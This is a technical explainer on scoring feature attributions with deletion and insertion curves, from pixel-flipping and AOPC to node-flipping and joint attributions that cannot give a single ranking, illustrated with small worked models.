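# Evaluating feature attributions with deletion curves: pixel-flipping, node removal and the problem of joint attributions

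## How deletion curves score an explanation

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, or feature, a relevance score that measures how much it contributed to the output. Features are pixels in an image, words in a text, and nodes in a graph, such as the atoms in a molecule. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people, have proposed dozens of methods for computing attributions.

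A deletion curve checks an attribution's feature scores against the model. An evaluator removes features from the input one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and plots the model's output after each removal. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wrote an attribution as a sum,

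$$f(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} R_i ,$$

where $x$ is an input with $d$ features, $f(x)$ is the model's output and $R_i$ is the score of feature $i$. A positive score marks evidence for the class in question and a negative score marks evidence against it.

### Why there is no answer key

Requiring the scores to add up to the output does not determine what they should be. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier. Suppose two features contribute +4 and −1 to an output of 3. The scores +4 and −1 sum to 3, but so do +2.4 and +0.6, which divide the 3 in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The second pair is worse because it presents evidence against the output as support for it. This is easy to see in a linear model, where the contributions are known, but not in a deep network, whose reasoning is what the explanation is supposed to uncover. Zhou and Shah (2022), in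 *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call the problem of checking correctness "fundamentally ill-posed" for this reason.

Agreement between methods doesn't help much either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

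Human judgement of an explanation does not measure whether it is right about the classifier. When Bach and colleagues explained a network that reads handwritten digits, some of the highest scores fell on blank pixels. Those scores make sense because the open left side helps identify a 3, and filling the gap makes an 8. An evaluator who marked the ink as the right answer would have penalised a correct explanation. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road to recognise the car, an explanation that highlights the road is right about the classifier, but it would be marked wrong if compared with a box drawn round the car.

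An explanation is plausible if people agree with it, and faithful if it matches what the model does. Deletion curves measure faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured both plausibility and faithfulness in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence. On movie reviews, the two measures ranked attention weights and LIME differently. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. The network's attention weights matched the human-marked passages better than LIME's scores did (0.417 against 0.280, where higher is better), but removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention.

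### Ranking, removing, recording

The procedure began as "pixel-flipping". Bach and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, rescaled so that white pixels had the value −1 and black pixels +1, and removed a pixel by multiplying it by −1. They tracked the prediction for the true digit, averaged over the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set. The prediction fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest scores first, and only slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. The scores therefore separated pixels that mattered to the network from pixels that did not, and the test did not require anyone to label those pixels in advance. The method suits digits because nearly every pixel is black or white and has an obvious opposite. Pixels in photographs do not, and Bach and colleagues remarked that a grey box may hide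 a flower but not a grey road.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned the idea into a general recipe for colour images. Let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the regions of the image sorted from the highest score to the lowest, and let $g$ be a function that destroys the information at one region. Then

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big),$$

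and the curve consists of the outputs $f(x^{(0)}), f(x^{(1)}), f(x^{(2)})$ and so on. Samek and colleagues named this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. The opposite order, least relevant first, goes by LeRF. A good attribution gives a MoRF curve that drops early and a LeRF curve that stays high for as long as possible.

They summarised the MoRF curve by the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

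$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle .$$

The sum adds up how far the output has fallen after each of $L$ removals, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images in the dataset. A larger value is better. In their experiments, a region was a 9 × 9 block of pixels and $g$ replaced the block with random values. They stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared about whether a method finds the most relevant regions, not how it sorts the irrelevant ones. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated every run ten times to reduce the effect of the random fill.

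Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output backwards through the network and splits it among the inputs, performed best on all three datasets. The same group had invented the method, so the result deserves some caution, though Samek and colleagues argue that the test rests on an assumption independent of how the method works. On one dataset, scores based on the gradient (how much the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel) ranked regions less usefully than a random order, even though their heatmaps could look like explanations.

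### What it means to remove a feature

Most models cannot accept an input with a hole in it, so something has to take the removed feature's place. The rule for what goes there is the removal operator. For images, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, use the formula

$$\Phi(X, A, M) = M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot A ,$$

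where $X$ is the original image, $A$ is a baseline image that supplies the replacements, $M$ is a mask with 1 at each pixel to keep and 0 at each pixel to remove, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The baseline may be black, grey, noise or a blurred copy of the original. With text the evaluator can simply delete the word, as Zhou and Shah do, or put a placeholder in its position.

The choice of filler depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing the missing features with one fixed reference, averaging the output over many references, and averaging it over inputs that share the remaining features. The last two generally give different results unless the features are statistically independent. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, report that evaluation results are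 highly sensitive to the removal operator. A deletion score therefore depends on the removal operator as well as the attribution and the model.

With the operator fixed, let $N$ be the set of all features and $f(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ keep their values. Then $f(N)$ is the original prediction and $f(\varnothing)$ is the output on an empty input. Let $T_k$ be the set of the $k$ features with the highest scores. The MoRF curve plots $f(N \setminus T_k)$ against $k$.

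### Deletion, insertion and their areas

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two measures that many image papers now report. Their deletion metric removes pixels in MoRF order and computes the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A small area is good. Their insertion metric starts from an empty canvas and adds pixels back, most relevant first, so the insertion curve is $f(T_k)$ and a large area is good.

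They used different removal operators for deletion and insertion. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so blurring would hardly count as removal. For insertion they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because pixels placed on a plain canvas create sharp outlines, and the classifier may report a balloon if the inserted region happens to be oval. Both choices are reasonable, but the deletion and insertion scores in such a table come from different kinds of damaged image.

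Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, give the example of an albatross photograph with an area of 0.27 under its deletion curve. They interpret this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier stops recognizing the bird. That interpretation is exact only if the curve stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. A curve that declines gradually can have the same area, so the area summarizes the curve and does not give a threshold.

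If removal runs through all the features, the AOPC for one input equals the original output minus the average height of its MoRF curve, so the order with the largest AOPC has the smallest deletion area. In practice, Samek and colleagues computed AOPC over only the first 100 regions, while Petsiuk and colleagues computed the deletion area over the full removal.

Research on text uses another pair of names. DeYoung and colleagues start from a rationale, a set $r$ of words offered as the reason for a prediction, and define

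$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(N) - f(N \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(N) - f(r),$$

with the probability of the predicted class as the output. Comprehensiveness is the confidence the model loses without the rationale, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the confidence it loses when it has nothing except the rationale, so here a low value is good, which trips up many readers. If a method gives each word a score instead of choosing a set, the evaluator has to cut the ranking somewhere. DeYoung and colleagues cut it at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. Zhou and Shah cut it everywhere:

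$$\kappa = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} \big[f(N) - f(N \setminus T_k)\big], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} \big[f(N) - f(T_k)\big].$$

In this form, the comprehensiveness $\kappa$ is the AOPC of a single input with removal continued until no features remain. The sufficiency $\sigma$ is the gap between the full output and the average height of the insertion curve. The text and image metrics are therefore computed from the same deletion and insertion curves.

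### A model with three features

Suppose a model adds up its inputs. Feature A contributes 5, B contributes 3 and C contributes 1, and the output on an empty input is 0, so the full output is 9. No feature changes the effect of another, so the scores 5, 3 and 1 are a complete account of the model. An explanation is called additive when the score of any set of features is the sum of the scores of its members.

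| Curve | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A, B, C (MoRF) | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Remove C, B, A (LeRF) | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Insert A, B, C | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 5.5 |

The AOPC of the MoRF order is 9 − 3.5 = 5.5. The three features can be removed in six orders, and the four missing from the table give curves with average heights of 4, 4, 5 and 5. The MoRF order gives the lowest curve of the six.

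For an additive model, removing features from the largest score to the smallest gives the lowest possible deletion curve. If a feature with a smaller score comes immediately before one with a larger score, swapping the two lowers the point between their removals by the difference between the scores and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. Repeated swaps lead to the sorted order, so no other order gives a lower curve. The sorted curve is also the lowest at every step, because the $k$ largest scores have the largest sum of any $k$ scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) states the underlying property that, in the additive case, the best set of $k$ features is contained in the best set of $k+1$. This property, nesting, allows one ranking to be right for every $k$.

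Hama and colleagues connect this to the Shapley value, a score from game theory that averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. In an additive model, a feature's Shapley value is its contribution, so sorting by Shapley values is optimal. They show that this sorting remains optimal when an increasing function is applied to the sum, as in logistic regression, where an S-shaped function turns the sum into a probability. An increasing function preserves the order of the sums, so the removal that lowers the sum most also lowers the probability most. For models with general interactions between features, they show that sorting by Shapley values can miss the best order.

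The six orders have an average height of 4.5, the same as the average height of a straight line from 9 to 0. For any additive model, random orders give, on average, the straight line between the curve's two end points, and Hama and colleagues propose measuring the area between the curve and that line. They had regression in mind, such as a model that predicts house prices, where neither end of the curve need be near zero and the raw area under it means little. With interactions, the random average moves off the line, so it is safer to run random orders on the actual model and compare, as Samek and colleagues did for images and DeYoung and colleagues did for text. On the movie reviews, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, and LIME's 0.187 has to be compared with that baseline.

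### Insertion is LeRF removal run backwards

The table contains one more regularity. The insertion curve reads 0, 5, 8, 9, and the LeRF removal curve reads 9, 8, 5, 0. They are the same curve in opposite directions. After LeRF removal has taken out the $k$ lowest-ranked features, the $d-k$ highest-ranked ones remain, and insertion passes through exactly that input on its way up. If the removal operator is the same for both, then

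$$\text{LeRF}(k) = f(T_{d-k}) = \text{insertion}(d-k)$$

for any model, additive or not. A study that reports both has therefore made one measurement and printed it twice. Brunke and colleagues rely on this relation when they equate MoRF with the deletion metric and LeRF with the insertion metric, and leave the latter names out of their experiments.

The MoRF curve in the table, by contrast, is 0, 1, 4, 9 when read backwards, which is not the insertion curve. MoRF removal passes through inputs that hold only the low-ranked features, which insertion adds last. Zhou and Shah note that, apart from the end points, their sequences of insertions and deletions "do not mirror each other".

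In an additive model, the insertion curve and the MoRF curve add up to the same total at each step (0 + 9, 5 + 4, 8 + 1, 9 + 0), so each determines the other. This relation invites confusion because it breaks once features interact. Consider a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "great" or "superb" and 0 otherwise, and a review that contains both. Inserting the words one at a time gives 0, 1, 1, and removing them gives 1, 1, 0. The first word alone is enough to produce the prediction, yet deleting it changes nothing, and a single curve would show only one of these facts.

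Møller and colleagues state a mirror identity that a quick reader could take for a claim about MoRF. They describe the deletion curve as the result of removing features "in the order of decreasing relevance", which in words is MoRF. Their formula is

$$c_{\text{del}}(i) = 1 - \delta\big(T_{d-i}\big),$$

where $\delta$ measures how close the model's output on the reduced input is to its output on the full one. The set inside the brackets is the $d-i$ top-ranked features. Those are the ones that stay, so the features that have gone are the $i$ lowest-ranked, and the formula describes LeRF removal. It also turns the curve upside down by subtracting from 1. From this they derive that the insertion area equals 1 minus the deletion area, which is correct for their formula up to a small term from the end points that shrinks as the number of features grows. It is not a result about the deletion metric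 of Petsiuk and colleagues. Møller and colleagues add that the identity needs one removal operator for both curves, whereas the usual practice, which they follow in their own scoring, fills with a constant for deletion and with a blur for insertion.

### From pixels to nodes

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) adapted pixel-flipping to graphs in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* and called it node-flipping. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it at each layer with information from the node's neighbours. The nodes might be words in a sentence's parse tree or atoms in a molecule. Schnake and colleagues also treat an image classifier as a graph neural network, with positions on a 14 × 14 grid as nodes.

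Removing a node from a graph also removes its edges, so the network loses both the node's own information and every route by which other nodes exchanged information through it. Removing a pixel, by contrast, leaves the rest of the image connected to the network as before. Node removal needs no filler value, which avoids the argument over whether to use grey or blur, but the remaining graph may have a shape that did not occur in training. For example, removing one central atom can split a molecule in two.

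Schnake and colleagues set two tasks. In the activation task, the evaluator starts with an empty graph and adds nodes to raise the output as fast as possible. A larger area under this insertion curve is better. In the pruning task, the evaluator starts with the full graph and removes nodes while changing the output as little as possible. The curve plots the absolute change $|f(S) - f(N)|$, where $S$ is the set of remaining nodes, so a smaller area is better. They average the plotted values over the sequence and call the result the area under the flipping curve, or AUFC.

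If every node has one positive score, pruning is LeRF removal, and the mirror relation makes the activation and pruning tasks nearly redundant. In the three-feature model, the activation values are 0, 5, 8 and 9, which average 5.5, and the pruning values are 0, 1, 4 and 9, which average 3.5. The two averages add up to 9, the full output, for any order the scores give, as long as the output never rises above its original value.

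When some scores are negative, the pruning order may not be the reverse of the activation order. Suppose three nodes have scores +5, +1 and −3. Activation adds them in that order, leaving the harmful node for last. Pruning removes the +1 node first, because that changes the predicted output least. Removing the −3 node next would bring the total removed to 1 − 3 = −2, while removing the +5 node would bring it to 1 + 5 = 6. Since −2 is closer to zero, the −3 node goes second. Pruning tests whether the explanation can find nodes that are irrelevant or that cancel one another, and activation tests whether it can find the nodes that drive the output up.

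In both tasks, the evaluator needs the explanation's prediction for the nodes in place at each step. If each node has one score, that prediction is the sum of those nodes' scores, and sorting the nodes by score gives the best order for activation, as with A, B and C. The explanations that Schnake and colleagues wanted to test also score groups of connected nodes. Sorting fails for these because a node's contribution depends on which other nodes are already present.

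## Why joint attributions do not give a single ranking

A joint attribution scores groups of features as well as single ones, for example words, word pairs and longer phrases. These scores do not rank the single features, but they give every set of features a subset score, which is the sum of the scores of all the features and groups within the set. The subset score estimates the model's output when only that set remains.

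With subset scores, an evaluator can find the pair of features that should keep the output highest, then the best set of three, and so on. But a larger set may not contain the smaller ones, so the sets may not give a single order.

### From joint scores to subset scores

The most detailed joint attribution divides the output among all possible sets of features. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, call the pieces multi-order terms. The term $\mu_L$ is the part of the output that the features in $L$ produce only as a group. Its usual definition is the Harsanyi dividend, from the branch of game theory that studies how players who win something together might divide it:

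$$\mu_L = \sum_{S \subseteq L} (-1)^{|L|-|S|} f(S).$$

If the output on an empty input is 0, the term of a single feature is the output on that feature alone. The term of a pair is $f(\{i,j\}) - f(\{i\}) - f(\{j\})$, the pair's output beyond the sum of its members' outputs. For three features, the formula subtracts the outputs on the three pairs from the output on all three. This subtracts each single feature twice, so the formula adds each one back once.

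The terms inside any set add up to the model's output on that set:

$$f(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} \mu_L .$$

The subset score is therefore exact for Harsanyi dividends. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) call these quantities Möbius interactions and note in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* that no other measure has this property. A positive term for a pair indicates synergy, and a negative term redundancy.

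The drawback is that the number of terms doubles with every added feature. A molecule with 30 atoms has about a billion sets of atoms. Fumagalli and colleagues compute exact interaction scores for one such molecule with only 7,693 runs of the model. This works because a node's representation in a network with $\ell$ layers depends only on nodes within $\ell$ steps of it, so atoms too far apart to influence the same node have no joint term. The method requires the final stage of the network to be linear.

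Many methods stop at pairs. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, explain models such as CLIP, which rate how well a caption matches an image. Their features are tokens, meaning image patches and pieces of text. Each token gets a score $e_i$, each pair gets a score $e_{ij}$, and the subset score is

$$\hat f(S) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in S} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} e_{ij},$$

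where $e_0$ is a constant. They choose the scores that bring $\hat f(S)$ closest to $f(S)$, in squared error, over random sets in which each token stays with probability $p$. A high $p$ makes the fit better on lightly damaged inputs, and a low $p$ makes it better on heavily damaged ones. The formula has no place for effects that involve three or more tokens, so this subset score is an approximation. It is still a large explanation: 196 image patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs.

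Some pair scores do not fit this formula. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, obtain them by applying Integrated Gradients twice. This single-feature method moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value and accumulates each feature's effect along the way. For the function $3x_1x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives each input 1.5. Applying it again splits the 1.5 of $x_1$ into 0.75 shared with $x_2$ and 0.75 for $x_1$ paired with itself. Reading that last 0.75 as the output with $x_1$ alone would be wrong, because the product is 0 whenever either factor is 0. The Harsanyi dividends are 0 for each input alone and 3 for the pair. Such pair scores show that the inputs interact, but they are not subset scores.

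### Walks through a graph neural network

GNN-LRP, Schnake and colleagues' method for graph neural networks, derives its joint scores from the network's internal computation. Nodes pass on information at every layer, so information reaches the output along walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, and may return to the same node. GNN-LRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation to split the output among the nodes of the top layer, then splits each node's share among the nodes that fed it from the layer below, and so on down to the input. Each chain of splits gives a score $R_W$ for one walk $W$.

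Sequences of edges are scored because the graph's connections enter the computation once per layer, and their effects multiply across layers. In a network with $T$ layers, the output behaves locally like a polynomial whose terms are products of $T$ edges. Schnake and colleagues prove that, for networks built from piecewise linear functions whose output scales in proportion to their input, products of exactly $T$ edges account for the entire output. A score for a single edge cannot represent such a product.

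The subset score of a group of nodes is the sum of all walks that stay inside it:

$$R_S = \sum_{W \subseteq S} R_W .$$

The sum of GNN-LRP's scores for the walks inside a subgraph is 0 for the empty graph and equals the network's output for the full graph. For other subgraphs, the sum is an estimate of the output, because GNN-LRP computes all its scores on the full graph and never runs the network on a smaller one.

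In the 2024 paper, Schnake and colleagues convert walk scores into multi-order terms by defining $\mu_L$ as the sum of the scores of all walks that visit every node in $L$ and no others. They prove that applying the Harsanyi formula to the walk-based subset scores gives the same terms. A walk through $T$ layers visits at most $T+1$ nodes, so the terms for larger groups are zero. They apply the idea to a language model that classifies the sentiment of "not very good", treating words as nodes. The terms for {not, good} and {not, very, good} are relatively large and the others are small, so most of the prediction depends on "not" and "good" occurring together.

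### Three features with no best order

Suppose a model has three features, A, B and C. Alone, A contributes 4 to the output, and B and C contribute 1 each. B and C add a further 8 when both are present. All other multi-order terms are 0, so the full output is 14. Suppose also that the joint attribution is perfect, so that every subset score equals the model's actual output. Any difficulty in ranking the features then comes from the model, not from a flaw in the explanation.

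The best single feature is A, with an output of 4. The best pair is B and C, with an output of 10, while A with either B or C gives only 5. The best pair does not contain the best single feature, so no single ranking can give the best set at both sizes.

The table lists three orders. B and C are interchangeable, so the other three orders give the same numbers.

| Order | Output after inserting 1, 2, 3 features | Sum | Output left after deleting 1, 2, 3 features | Sum |
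|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4, 5, 14 | 23 | 10, 1, 0 | 11 |
| B, A, C | 1, 5, 14 | 20 | 5, 1, 0 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 1, 10, 14 | 25 | 5, 4, 0 | 9 |
| Best set at each size | 4, 10, 14 | 28 | 5, 1, 0 | 6 |

For insertion, choosing the best set separately at each size gives a sum of 28. No order can reach this, because going from {A} to {B, C} means removing A. Compared with those sets, starting with A loses 5 at size two and starting with B loses 3 at size one, so the best order is B, C, A, with a sum of 25.

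For deletion, the best order is B, A, C, with the lowest sum, 6. Removing B also removes the 8 that B and C produce together. C is then worth only 1, so A, worth 4, is the next feature to remove. Removing C before A raises the sum to 9. The best deletion order therefore puts A between B and C, while the best insertion order keeps B and C together, so any single ranking gives a worse result than the best on at least one curve.

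The deletion order reaches the lowest possible output at every size, 5 with {A, C} and 1 with {C}. The sets with the lowest outputs are nested here, even though those with the highest outputs are not.

Baniecki and colleagues avoid the problem by not using a single order. For each size $k$, they use the subset scores to pick the set with the highest expected output and the set with the lowest, run the model on both, and add up the differences over all sizes. In the example, the differences are 4 − 1, 10 − 5 and 14 − 14, for a total of 8. An additive explanation has to take all its sets from one ranking, and the highest total any ranking gives here is 2, with B, C, A. So a joint explanation can score higher on this metric partly because it may drop a feature that it included at the previous size. I think that is legitimate if the aim is to find the best set of each size, but the resulting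 curve no longer shows features being added one by one.

### Redundant features reverse the pattern

In another model, D and E are redundant, like "great" and "superb" in the earlier review. The output is 6 with either one alone or with both together. F always adds 4. The multi-order terms are 6 for D, 6 for E, 4 for F and −6 for the pair D and E, which sum to the full output of 10.

In this model, the insertion order D, F, E gives outputs of 6, 10 and 10, the highest possible at every size. For deletion, the sets with the lowest output are not nested, because the lowest pair is {D, E}, with 6, and the lowest single feature is F, with 4. Taking the lowest set at each size gives 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, but the best deletion order, F, D, E, leaves 6, 6 and 0, a sum of 12.

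The two models mirror each other because a pair of features that looks synergistic when an evaluator adds features looks redundant when the evaluator removes them, and vice versa. In the first model, removing either B or C alone lowers the output by 9, but removing both lowers it by only 10, so they look redundant. In the second, removing either D or E alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 6, so they look synergistic. In a model with both kinds of pair, a single ranking can fail on both curves at once.

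### When one ranking is enough

Additive explanations do give a single ranking, because their best sets are nested and sorting the features by score finds them. Baniecki and colleagues prove this for subset scores (their Proposition 1): if all pair scores are zero, the top $k$ features form the highest-scoring set of size $k$ and the bottom $k$ the lowest, so one sorted list serves both curves. They add that the sets lose this nested structure once the explanation includes interactions. The examples above show that nesting is then no longer guaranteed but can still occur, since the best sets can be nested for one curve and not for the other.

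Møller and colleagues show that one ranking can be optimal at every size if the best subsets are nested, even without additivity. Let $T_n^*$ be the set of $n$ features that alone keep the model's output closest to the original. By definition, no ranking can do better than $T_n^*$ at size $n$. If each set contains the one before it, an evaluator can list the feature in $T_1^*$, then the one that $T_2^*$ adds, and so on. This ranking reaches the maximum at every size, so it has the largest possible area under the insertion curve. Any other ranking with the same area must also select a best subset at every size.

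Logistic regression has nested best sets, and so does the model with D and E for insertion, but Møller and colleagues grant that nesting is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models". They argue that their method, which trains a network to produce rankings with a large area, is still reasonable without it, because it looks for scores whose top features work well across all set sizes. Such a ranking is a compromise between sizes. On the A, B, C model, the ranking with the largest insertion area is B, C, A, which gives up 3 at size one to gain 5 at size two. Møller and colleagues also point out that anyone who presents a single heatmap already assumes an ordering, and that the alternative is a different map for each $k$.

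Whether the best sets are nested can depend on how they are defined. Baniecki and colleagues select them by the explanation's subset scores, while Møller and colleagues define them by the model's output. An additive explanation's best sets are always nested, even when the model's are not. Such an explanation therefore gives an unambiguous order, but that order may be wrong for the model.

### What a single score per feature leaves out

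An obvious way out is to convert the joint scores into one score per feature and sort those. The Shapley value does this by splitting each multi-order term equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{L \ni i} \frac{\mu_L}{|L|} .$$

In the first model, A keeps its 4. B and C each get their own 1 plus half of the joint 8, which makes 5. These values correctly add up to 14, but they predict the wrong output for several subsets.

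| Features kept | Model's output | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B, or C | 1 | 5 |
| A and B, or A and C | 5 | 9 |
| B and C | 10 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 14 | 14 |

An additive model with contributions of 4, 5 and 5 has the same Shapley values, so a reader cannot tell from the values which of the two models produced them. Butler and colleagues make the same point about single-feature attributions in general, using a model of bicycle rentals in which the effect of wind speed depends on temperature. Summing their pair scores over all partners gives the single-feature scores, but the pair scores cannot be recovered from the sums.

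Sorting by Shapley values gives B, C, A (or C, B, A), which is the best insertion order, but its deletion sum is 9, while the best order's is 6. In the redundant model, the Shapley values of D, E and F are 3, 3 and 4. Sorting gives F, D, E, which is the best deletion order, but its insertion sum is 24, while the best order's is 26. The Shapley ranking is therefore best for only one curve in each model, and that curve differs between the two models.

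An attribution method that gives interchangeable features the same score cannot produce the best deletion order, which is B, A, C. The Shapley value, for example, gives two features the same value if swapping them never changes the model's output. B and C are interchangeable, so any such method ranks them next to each other, with A either before or after both.

The conversion also involves a choice. Baniecki and colleagues show that their pairwise explanation reduces to single-feature scores of the form

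$$e_i + p \sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij},$$

where $p$ is the probability of keeping each token in the random sets used for fitting. In the A, B, C model, A scores 4 for any $p$, while B and C score $1 + 8p$. With $p = 0.5$ they get 5, the same as their Shapley values. With $p = 0.3$ they get 3.4, and A moves to the front of the ranking. The order flips at $p = 0.375$. Baniecki and colleagues use 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in their experiments, so the same joint explanation could yield different rankings within the range they tested.

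### Scoring presence and scoring absence

Insertion and deletion disagree partly because they measure different things. Deletion measures how much the output falls when a feature is removed, and insertion measures how much the feature achieves without the rest. For B these values are 9 and 1.

In the 2024 paper, Schnake and colleagues express such questions as queries that select some of the multi-order terms and add them up. A query for the presence of $S$ selects every term that involves at least one member of $S$. These total $f(N) - f(N \setminus S)$, the loss from removing $S$. A query for the absence of $S$ selects the remaining terms, which total $f(N \setminus S)$, the output after removing $S$. A combined query for the presence of $S$ and the absence of everything else selects the terms that lie entirely inside $S$, which total $f(S)$.

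For B, presence gives 1 + 8 = 9, absence gives 4 + 1 = 5, and presence with A and C absent gives 1. Ranking the features by presence puts B and C first, with 9 each, and A last, with 4. Ranking them by presence with the other two absent puts A first, with 4, and B and C last, with 1 each. The presence scores add up to 22, more than the full output of 14, because they include the joint 8 twice, once for B and once for C.

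Human annotations show that both kinds of score are useful. Schnake and colleagues compared them for a language model that classifies sentiment. In one dataset, annotators had rated each phrase without seeing the rest of the sentence, and the score of a phrase with everything else absent matched their ratings better. In a dataset of film reviews, annotators had marked passages with the whole review in view, and the presence score, which includes the context, matched better. These results are evidence about plausibility and do not show which score is more faithful to the model. It would be odd to ask which is more faithful, since both scores come from the same terms.

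Schnake and colleagues predict the output with the absence query when features are removed and with the combined query when they are added, which they describe as modelling removal and addition differently. With the unweighted terms they use, the two queries give the same number whenever the same features remain. For example, removing B leaves A and C, and both queries return 5. The difference is that they build the removal order starting from all the features and the insertion order starting from none. If both orders were exactly optimal, the highest insertion curve and the highest removal curve would pass through the same sets in opposite directions. A search that adds or removes one feature at a time can still produce different orders from the two starting points. The earlier paper on graph networks includes a related warning that adding one node at a time can underrate a joint explanation,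 because it may miss groups of nodes that matter only together.

### How large the error of single scores can be

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, ask how far single-feature scores must be from the model if someone checks them on every subset. They give each feature a score $\alpha_i$ and define the insertion error of a subset as

$$\left| f(S) - f(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \right| ,$$

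then add up this error over all subsets. The deletion error does the same with the loss $f(N) - f(N \setminus S)$ in place of the gain.

In the A, B, C model, no additive explanation has a total insertion error below 16. An additive explanation's score for {B, C} equals the sum of its scores for {B} and {C}, whereas the model's output for {B, C} is 8 more than the sum of its outputs for {B} and {C}. The errors on those three sets must therefore add up to at least 8. The same argument with A present in every set gives at least another 8 over four other sets. The Shapley values 4, 5 and 5 have a total error of exactly 16, but so do the scores 4, 1 and 1, which lead to a worse insertion order.

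You et al. prove their bounds for particular functions with inputs of 0 or 1, and they evaluate them where all inputs are 1. For deletion, the function is the product of all $d$ features. With two features, removing either one lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, so the scores would each have to be 1 and yet sum to 1. For insertion, the theorem splits the features into three groups of equal size, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, and the function is the product over $S_1 \cup S_2$ plus the product over $S_2 \cup S_3$. A single product would not be enough, because scoring every feature 0 would be wrong only on the full set, where the error is 1.

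Finding the scores with the smallest total error is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, whose solutions here give lower bounds on that error. The theorems show that any valid solution of the dual gives such a bound, but they do not establish how large the errors are. You et al. solved the problem numerically for 2 to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve to the results. Continued exponential growth beyond 20 features is a conjecture.

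The growth in total error also overstates the growth in error per subset, because the number of subsets doubles with every feature. For deletion, the fitted curve gives a total error of about 185,000 at 20 features. Over about a million subsets, this averages about 0.18 on an output of 1, which is substantial. For insertion, scoring every feature 0 keeps the total error at $2 \cdot 2^{d/3}$, because only subsets that contain one of the two products have a nonzero output. With 18 features, the total is 128 over 262,144 subsets. The average error is tiny because almost all of these subsets have an output of 0.

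Scoring groups of features removes the error altogether. For the single product, one group containing all the features, with a score of 1, has no deletion error. For the two overlapping products, two groups with a score of 1 each have no insertion error. You et al. extend this to polynomials in general, with at most one group per term. In insertion, a group counts once all its members are present. In deletion, it counts as lost once any member is removed, which is the presence query again.

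These bounds concern the size of the scores, not their order. In the single product, every order of the features gives the same insertion curve and the same deletion curve, so every ranking is optimal even though no set of single scores is accurate. The two overlapping products also have an optimal ranking, which puts the features of $S_2$ first, then those of $S_1$, then those of $S_3$. Deleting any feature of $S_2$ brings the output to 0, and inserting in this order completes a product as early as possible. So for the functions that You and colleagues use to show that single scores fail, one ranking is best at every size for both curves. Rankings fail instead when the best sets of different sizes are not nested, and the A, B, C model shows that this can happen with only three features.

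## Searching for an order: greedy, beam and randomised methods

Because a joint attribution does not rank the features, an evaluator who wants a deletion or insertion curve has to search for an order.

The search can be guided by the explanation or by the model. An explanation-guided search compares the scores the explanation gives to subsets and runs the model only at the end, to plot the curve for the order it found. If the explanation is wrong, the order and the curve will usually be poor, which is how the test is supposed to reveal the error. A model-guided search runs the model on every candidate subset and keeps the candidates with the best outputs. It doesn't use an explanation, so a good curve from it is no evidence that any explanation is right. Researchers use model-guided orders to see how good a curve could get, and some propose them as explanations.

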